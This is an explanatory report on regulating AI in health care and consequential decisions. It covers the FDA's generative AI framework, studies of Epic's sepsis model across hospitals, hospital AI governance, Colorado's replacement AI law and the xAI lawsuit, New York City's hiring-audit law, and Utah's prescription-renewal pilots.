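By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI. Aidoc's devices use a foundation model, but they do not count as generative because they only report whether each of a fixed set of conditions seems to be present. Some generative products have entered an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

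On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate such devices. The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first is how much the software does, from giving information, to directing a user towards an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. A program that explains a leaflet would rank low on both, and one that adjusts insulin doses by itself would rank high. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that this resembles the way device makers already weigh the probability and severity of harm.

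The FDA would then assess the device's competence, roughly as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. The company would run the device through standard test questions and cases, then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, perhaps with past patient records, actors playing patients, or the device running in the background while doctors work as usual. Since no company can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is doubtful about this trade because, in her firm's experience, the device centre has been reluctant to make it even where its own guidance allows it.

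A device maker would still have to evaluate its finished product, even if another company built the model inside it. The model's developer could give the FDA confidential information in a "master file", which device makers could refer to in their own applications. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared the developer to a gel capsule maker that may not want to share its recipe with the drug company using the capsule. Filing the information would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA would get some of the evidence that model-level approval would produce, but only from developers that chose to provide it.

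Updates are harder to handle because a model developer may change its model without the device maker's agreement. A change control plan covers changes the device maker intends to make, and a device maker cannot promise to test an update before release if it does not control the release. The FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would help. The simplest answer seems to be a contract that keeps the old version available until the device maker has tested the new one, though a small device company may have trouble getting those terms from a large AI developer.

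The FDA has said that the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. It received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to apply them only to software that the law counts as a device. Covington expects formal policy to take several months to several years.

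### Whether a list of uses can cover a general-purpose model

People who think the existing system can cope point out that the FDA never has to approve the model itself. A company chooses which functions its product offers, and it can test those. Aidoc's foundation model could presumably learn to detect hundreds of conditions, but radiologists receive flags only for the ones that Aidoc has tested. AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, argued after the 2024 meeting that the FDA already has the tools it needs for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

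The American College of Radiology answered that the FDA must update its approval routes. The difficulty is clearest with conversational products. A patient may open an assistant for diabetes and ask about chest pain. If the assistant refuses to discuss it, it stays within its indications but may leave the patient without urgent advice. If it answers, it is doing something nobody tested. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA counts uncertainty about the bounds of intended use among the risks of generative AI.

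Approval by indication works well when a device's possible outputs form a closed list, even a long one. It does not work for open conversation unless the company restricts the product so much that it loses most of its value. The competency approach is meant to avoid this problem by changing what the FDA approves. A medical board tests a sample of what a doctor should know, then licenses the doctor to practise broadly. An AI system that passed a similar exam would be approved for a field of medicine, which has a much vaguer boundary than "adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy". Doctors also train under supervision for years and can lose their licences, so exams are only one of the safeguards. For a device, monitoring after sale would have to provide the rest.

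This broader kind of approval would still not cover a chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would mean regulating a product based on how people use it instead of what its maker says it is for. The FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices.

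## Testing approved medical AI at each hospital

A company can sell the same FDA-cleared software to a big-city teaching hospital and to a rural hospital with 20 beds. If the software doesn't work equally well in both, there is a good case for a second decision at each hospital. Researchers have examined this most closely for a program that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to miss.

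### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic health records, the software in which hospitals keep patients' charts. In 2018 it released a model that reads a patient's chart every 15 minutes and scores the risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals started using it. Because the FDA had not reviewed the model, the hospitals relied mainly on Epic's own figures on how well it worked.

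Researchers at the University of Michigan then ran the model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but the researchers found 63 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

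At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 percent). Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight to find one case. Alerts are most useful for patients whose doctors have not yet noticed the problem, but the model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

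This study is weaker evidence than it seems that AI fails when it moves to a new hospital, though it is often cited as proof. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. Under that method, a model gets credit for flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and removed scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Much of the gap may therefore come from the choice of definition, not from Michigan's patients.

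### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can fine-tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The area under the curve ranged from 82 to 92 percent, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the old version. The new version did better at every site, so the 2021 result no longer applies to Epic's current product. But in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original, while 95 had the new one.

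The four systems still got different results. The table shows what happened when each set its alert threshold to catch 60 percent of cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Patients without sepsis left alone (specificity) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
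| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

No single national threshold would have suited all four hospital systems. Michigan would have missed more than 40 percent of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Each system had fine-tuned its own copy of the model, so the scores are not strictly comparable, and it is not possible to tell from the study how the model performs without fine-tuning.

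A sepsis model's measured performance can also vary with the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. On the same patients, the area under the curve was 85, 89 or 94 percent, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. That range is nearly as wide as the range across the four health systems.

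### How many sites test a cleared device

Unlike Epic's model, a cleared device comes with a public summary of the evidence the FDA relied on. In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe their 2021 review of the summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 93 of them, the summary did not report testing at more than one site. For 126, the company had tested the device only on data that already existed.

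Researchers trained three copies of software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, each on patients from a different hospital. They then tested each copy at the other two hospitals, where accuracy dropped substantially. At one of the three hospitals, in Boston, the gap in accuracy between white and Black patients was 1.8 times as large with one outside copy as with the copy trained there, and 4.5 times as large with the other.

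Reporting has improved since. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the summaries of 1,227 devices. The share that mentioned testing at several sites rose from about 20 percent to more than 50 percent, but the share with prospective tests, which follow new patients, stayed near 10 percent. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that 82 percent of 691 summaries did not give the number of sites. Its sample ended in July 2023 and included many older devices, which probably explains part of the difference. Among the summaries that gave a number, the median was four, so Aidoc's test on scans from six sites was better than usual.

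The FDA sees more than it publishes, so a company may have run a test that the public summary omits. But a hospital still cannot tell from the summary whether anyone has tried the device on patients like its own. Buyers also want to know more than how accurate a device is. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found three devices whose linked studies measured results such as deaths or readmissions.

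### Why accuracy changes with the place

Hospitals treat different patients. At Emory, 72 percent of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 percent at Michigan. Sepsis that starts during a hospital stay is harder to predict because those patients already have complicated illnesses. The difficulty also varies within a hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the area under the curve for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 90 percent in the emergency department, 82 percent on the wards and 76 percent in intensive care.

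Equipment and paperwork also differ between hospitals. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate medical AI, lists scanner properties, imaging protocols, coding habits and documentation practices among the things that can mislead a model. If one hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular scanner, a model may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

How quickly a hospital returns blood counts affects how useful Epic's sepsis model is. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count has not come back. At Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the definition in that first hour without a blood count, so the model could not reliably warn of their sepsis. At Emory, 10 percent did.

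Finally, staff decide what happens after an alert. Across the four systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours, and people who see that many false alarms may stop responding. Their responses can also make the model look more accurate than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, those orders help to classify the patient as having sepsis.

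### The same test where disease is rarer

As with the eye test for diabetes, a larger share of a system's alarms are false where the disease is rare, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose two hospitals each use a system with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent on 10,000 patients.

In the first hospital, 10 percent of patients have the disease. The system flags 800 of those 1,000 people, and it also flags 900 of the 9,000 who are healthy. Of its 1,700 alarms, 47 percent are true. In the second hospital, 2 percent have the disease. The system flags 160 of those 200 people and 980 of the 9,800 others, so only 14 percent of its 1,140 alarms are true. In general, the share of true alarms is

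(sensitivity × disease rate) ÷ [sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate)].

The second hospital could raise the threshold. If that cut sensitivity to 65 percent and raised specificity to 97 percent, the system would raise 424 alarms, of which 31 percent would be true, but it would miss 70 of the 200 patients instead of 40. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous a missed case is and how many nurses are free to check alarms. The hospital knows its staffing far better than the FDA or the manufacturer does.

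Specificity varies between hospitals, as does the disease rate. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate of the four systems, yet a larger share of its alarms were true than at Michigan, because the model flagged a smaller share of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6 percent of MetroHealth's alarms would have been true. A hospital therefore has to measure its own results, because it can't predict them from its disease rate and a published accuracy figure.

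### How a hospital approves a system

A hospital controls which software its staff can use with patients' records, so it can refuse a product that the FDA has cleared. The decision usually starts with a committee. Batchelder and Dale (2026) describe the committee at North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Newport, Vermont. They argue that a hospital needs a process for evaluating tools, approving particular uses, monitoring the results and explaining its decisions. The chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland told Becker's Hospital Review that his organisation reviews AI more thoroughly when the risk is higher.

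A silent trial gives a committee the strongest evidence it can get. The system runs on real patients, but nobody treating them sees the output. Mass General Brigham ran one before deciding whether to use Epic's new version. It trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits, then had it score patients in 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. The alerts could not influence anyone's decisions, which removes the distortion described above.

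The hospitals could use the trial results to choose a threshold. Across all visits, a score of 9 gave the best balance. It caught 82 percent of sepsis cases but flagged 21 percent of visits, and 11 percent of those flags were correct. A threshold of 18 worked better for patients admitted through the emergency department. A committee could reasonably approve the model for one department and refuse it for another, which is a much more specific decision than the FDA makes.

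Committees also have to keep monitoring a model after approving it, because patients, scanners and software change. The Massachusetts researchers checked accuracy weekly and saw no decline, but their trial lasted only five and a half months. A silent trial can't show whether alerts help patients, because nobody acts on them. Dutta and colleagues cite one study that linked the older model to fewer sepsis deaths, but they consider the study's before-and-after design prone to bias.

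The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit founded by clinicians, published guidance in September 2025 to try to standardise this work. According to Fierce Healthcare, it tells hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a product, whether they can test it locally and how they checked for bias. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) lists testing on local data and regular bias audits among its elements.

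The guidance is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It also lets each organisation decide what counts as "appropriate local validation", according to Healthcare Innovation. That makes it usable in a small clinic, but a hospital could claim to have followed it after only reading the vendor's brochure and holding one meeting. The Joint Commission and CHAI planned to add detailed playbooks and then a voluntary certification, HIT Consultant (2025) reported. A certificate would mean more if it required a hospital to show results from its own patients.

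### How many hospitals test

Most hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it. In a national survey, 71 percent of these hospitals reported checking most or all of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 63 percent the year before (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). The share that checked most or all of their models for bias rose from 44 to 57 percent. Two thirds had a committee or task force dedicated to evaluating predictive AI.

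Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 76 percent had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41 percent of independent hospitals. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey to count how many hospitals tested models for accuracy, tested them for bias and monitored them after launch. About 47 percent of hospitals with predictive models did all three for most or all of their models, and 33 percent did none of the three for that many.

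These figures probably overstate how much local testing hospitals do. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes when only another hospital in its system had run the tests. It did not ask what a test involved or whether any product had failed one.

Hospitals are increasingly using generative AI, which is harder to test than predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use is software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Unlike a sepsis alert, which is either right or wrong, a note can be mostly accurate but leave out an allergy. A committee therefore needs people to compare a sample of notes with the recordings,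 which takes more staff time than comparing a predictive model's scores with diagnoses.

### Small hospitals and shared testing

Small hospitals have less money for this work. Advisory Board (2025) reported a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book Research, in which small hospitals devoted a median of 2.3 percent of their IT quality or safety budgets to AI governance, while large systems devoted 6.8 percent of much bigger budgets. The sample is small, but the difference is in the same direction as in the federal survey.

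Even with enough money, a small hospital would have too few patients to test a system well. The two smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts trial together had 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months, or about 50 each. If a system caught 40 of 50 cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent. The hospital would struggle to tell a good system from a mediocre one, and it could learn almost nothing about whether the system worked worse for a minority group. For a rarer disease, it might wait years for enough cases.

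Requiring every hospital to run a full trial would therefore heavily burden the hospitals that would learn least from it. Some would give up useful software, and others would run trials only to meet the requirement. But exempting them would leave their patients with the least protection, even though these hospitals may differ most from the teaching hospitals where developers usually test their software.

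Hospitals would do better to share the work. In Massachusetts, the model trained on data from the whole hospital group had an area under the curve of 89 percent at the two smallest hospitals, about the same as at the academic centres. An independent hospital has no such group, but it could join a regional network. In *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), the American Heart Association offers its network of hospitals, which already contribute to its quality registries, as a base for developing and testing ways to evaluate AI. Such a network could pool patient data and publish results for each type of hospital, so that a rural hospital could look up results from others like itself.

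The small hospital would still have to do the few checks that nobody else can do. It would have to confirm that the software reads its records correctly, count the alerts while the software runs silently for a few weeks, and make sure somebody is on duty to answer them. These checks don't require many cases of disease.

Sharing results would also warn other hospitals about products that perform poorly. The Michigan researchers published their results in 2021, so other hospitals could learn from them. If a hospital drops a product after a disappointing silent trial and doesn't publish the results, other hospitals learn nothing from it. The Joint Commission guidance encourages hospitals to report safety events confidentially to independent organisations, but a disappointing silent trial may never count as a safety event because it harms no patient.

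## State rules for AI uses and Utah's agreements for single deployments

Unlike hospital committees, which can turn down software before any patient depends on it, state officials can rarely block an AI system before it is used, even in states with AI laws. Apart from the frontier laws, which cover developers of the largest models, most state AI laws put duties on companies that use AI in a particular setting, such as hiring, lending or therapy. A company that carries out these duties needs no permit. Utah is the main exception. It signs agreements that each let one company's AI do one job that state law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals.

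### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, defined as AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Those decisions concerned education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A system's risk level therefore depended on its use. The same chatbot was high-risk when a landlord used it to rank applicants for a flat, but not when he used it to write the advertisement.

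Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or outcome between groups, intended or not. For employers this meant a risk management programme, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). In an impact assessment, the company had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyse the risk of discrimination, name its performance measures, and explain how it would monitor the system. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. A company that did all of this gained a presumption in court that it had taken reasonable care.

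The assessment resembled the safety case that California asks of a robotaxi company, except that no official had to accept it. A company wrote the assessment, kept it on file and deployed the system. The attorney general could ask to see the assessment later. Developers had 90 days to report a system after finding that it had caused or probably caused discrimination. Each violation could cost $20,000.

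### xAI's lawsuit and the replacement

Governor Jared Polis publicly expressed misgivings when he signed the Act, and in 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general over the Act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. xAI argued, among other things, that key provisions were too vague, that the Act burdened commerce outside Colorado, and that it violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee.

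The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). In *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, the department objected on equal protection grounds that companies would have to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, and that the Act exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. It argued that a company can only even out results between races or sexes by treating people differently because of race or sex. That argument also applies well beyond AI, because federal law has treated some unintended disparities in hiring as unlawful since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971.

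Without waiting for a ruling, Colorado's legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May; both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuit probably hurried them, but it was not the only cause. Legislators had already convened several task forces on the 2024 Act, and businesses had complained since its passage that it would drive AI firms to other states.

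The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the 90-day reports. Companies therefore no longer have a new duty to prevent unintended disparities, which was the Justice Department's main target. A law that mostly requires disclosures can still be challenged in court. xAI has also sued California over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, and it appealed to the Ninth Circuit after a district judge refused to block the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

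### What Colorado will require from 2027

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Eight fields | Seven fields, without legal services |
| Role of the AI | A substantial factor in the decision | More than a minor factor, and one that affects the outcome |
| Discrimination | New duty of reasonable care | Existing discrimination law |
| Internal work | Risk programme, impact assessments, annual reviews | Records kept for three years |
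| Rights after a refusal | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation, correction of data, human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Suppose a landlord uses software to score a woman's rental application, then turns her down. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the landlord must already have posted a clear notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must send her a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. It must also tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used. If she discovers that the software counted somebody else's eviction against her, she can have the record corrected, but the law gives her no right to correct the score itself.

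She can then ask for a person to reconsider. The reviewer must be trained for the job, have authority to overrule the software, and look at the original evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. But the landlord has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a large property company might argue that reviewing every refusal costs too much.

The developer must give the landlord documents describing the software's intended uses, known limitations and kinds of training data, along with instructions for monitoring it. If an update is likely to change the results materially, the developer must notify its customers within a reasonable time. Neither company sends anything to the state first, so the update doesn't need official approval.

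The law excludes chatbots that only answer questions or make recommendations, if nobody intends or markets them for consequential decisions and the terms of use prohibit using them that way. A landlord who set up a general chatbot to rank tenants would probably lose the exclusion, because any person's intent counts, but the chatbot's developer would owe that landlord no documents. The law also exempts some areas that other regulators already cover, including medical devices under FDA oversight and most of what hospitals and doctors in Colorado do. It treats insurers subject to the state's separate law on insurance algorithms as already complying.

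Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, through the state's consumer protection act. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. An applicant can't sue under this law, but she can still sue for discrimination. In such a suit the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and a contract that shifts one party's share onto the other is void.

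The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, and may define more precisely when software "materially influences" a decision. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two fifths of one full-time employee's time. That might pay for someone to answer complaints, but it won't pay for anyone to look for companies that have decided the law does not apply to them.

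### Texas and Illinois

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers nearly every setting but prohibits little. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or produce child sexual abuse material. A difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove intent, so an employer whose software accidentally rejects far more women than men would not break this Act, although federal employment law might still apply. State agencies have additional duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with AI. The attorney general enforces the Act after giving a company 60 days to fix a violation, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix.

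An Illinois law signed in August 2025 restricts AI in a single setting, therapy. AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes sessions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

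The Illinois rule is easy to enforce because an app that offers therapy by AI is illegal however well it works, so nobody has to test it. The rule also has no procedure for granting an exception to a company with strong trial results. Utah's law on mental health chatbots, passed the same year, allows them but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information.

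### New York City's audits of hiring software

The best evidence on whether use-based rules work comes from New York City, which passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool that largely decides whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

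The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each group and divides it by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. Federal hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 makes the audit a condition for using the tool, but the audit does not work as an approval because the law sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

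*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on a search by 155 student investigators, who looked for the required documents from 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tools. Others may have concluded that their tools fell outside the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides this itself and does not have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

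Employers with the worst audit results also have some reason not to publish them. A published audit with a low ratio is evidence for anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while the fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500, though fines can add up for each day of use.

The city did little to find out who was breaking the rules. The New York State Comptroller audited the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while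 the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA. The department has promised to enforce the law more actively.

The department received only two complaints in those two years. Complaints were never likely to fill the gap, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her, and if the employer posts no notice, nothing prompts her to complain. Colorado's law goes further by requiring companies to explain a refusal to each person refused, but it too leaves each company to decide first whether the law covers it.

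An approval requirement makes companies identify themselves before they start. California can therefore easily find out which companies run commercial robotaxis, whereas New York City has difficulty finding out which companies use hiring software. Approval doesn't remove disputes about what the law covers, as Tesla's Cybercabs showed, but it gives officials an initial list of companies.

### How a Utah agreement works

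Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company can ask the office to relax a state rule that hinders it. The agency that enforces the rule, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the resulting "regulatory mitigation agreement", according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks for up to 12 months. The office may grant two extensions of 12 months each and may end an agreement at any time for any reason.

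According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the first agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions. Companies in any regulated field can apply, but health care has dominated because its rules are the strictest.

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, a company that treats acne, is an approval in the sense that the company could not go ahead if officials refused, because software that issues prescriptions would otherwise break state rules on who may practise medicine. Officials insist that such agreements are not approvals. The terms of this one grant only regulatory mitigation and forbid the company to imply that the state endorses it (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)). The disclaimer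 is still useful to patients, because the state has decided only that a product is worth studying under supervision and has not found it safe and effective.

Utah has approvals for AI prescribing while Colorado has none for AI hiring because state law had reserved prescribing for licensed people long before AI, so a company needed an exception. No state has licensed the people who screen job applications. A legislature that wanted prior approval for hiring software would have to create a new requirement, over the objections of employers already using the software.

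### Renewing prescriptions with Doctronic

Utah's best-known agreement lets a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The patient confirms her identity and answers questions about her health, and the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. The chatbot can renew 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but no controlled substances. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

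Deseret News (2026) reported that before launch, Doctronic showed regulators a comparison with human clinicians on 500 urgent care cases, in which its treatment plans matched theirs 99.2 percent of the time. This was weak evidence for using it to renew prescriptions, because an urgent care clinician diagnoses a new patient, while the main danger in a renewal is missing something that has changed since the last prescription, such as a new drug that interacts with the old one.

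The agreement deals with the missing evidence by starting the pilot under supervision. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. Originally, the pilot could leave this phase after 250 renewals in total. The state now requires 250 renewals for each group of medicines, and a group advances only if the office agrees. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood pressure pills provide little evidence about antidepressants. In the second phase, Doctronic's doctors check about 10 percent of cases afterwards.

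Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91 percent of the time. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases, and physicians thought it was right in 69 percent of those and too cautious in the rest. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about two that neither physician accepted and referred about nine that a physician would have approved.

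The errors leaned towards caution. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that the disagreements generally involved mild risks and that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might have missed a symptom the chatbot failed to ask about. Agreement rates also don't show whether patients did well afterwards. The state has since started an independent evaluation and removed two drugs from the list, a sedative used for headaches (butalbital) and a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms (flecainide).

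Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, for renewing some psychiatric prescriptions, sets stricter requirements, apparently because officials learned from the Doctronic agreement. A clinician must review the first 250 requests in advance and agree with more than 98 percent of them, then review the next 1,000 afterwards and agree with 99 percent, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 percent would have missed both thresholds if the two companies measure agreement the same way.

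### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, one each for refills, pelvic floor therapy and acne (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, which costs $4.99 a month. It goes further than Doctronic's pilot because the AI assesses a patient and starts a treatment that no doctor has previously prescribed to them.

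The state offset the task's greater difficulty by choosing a low-risk use. Nolla's AI may treat only adults with milder acne, and only with creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order pills or hormonal treatments. Fixed rules stop it from treating patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding or have severe acne. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a doctor at any hour.

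Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a doctor's involvement decreases in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The office's description of the review is stricter in places. It requires two physicians to approve each prescription at first, at least 95 percent agreement and no missed safety stops before supervision loosens, and finally monthly audits of at least a tenth of cases.

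| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of 191 drugs | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions of acne creams and gels |
| Physician checks before the prescription goes out | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks afterwards | About 10 percent | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
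| Long-term check | Random sampling | Sampling, and audits after incidents | Weekly sample |

These samples are too small to rule out rare serious errors. By the same arithmetic that made 50,000 miles weak evidence about robotaxis, 100 patients without a serious error rule out only error rates above 3 percent, and 500 rule out only rates above 0.6 percent. That is probably enough for a cream that may irritate the skin, but it would not be enough for a drug that could stop someone's heart. The office's policy is to demand more evidence as the possible harm grows.

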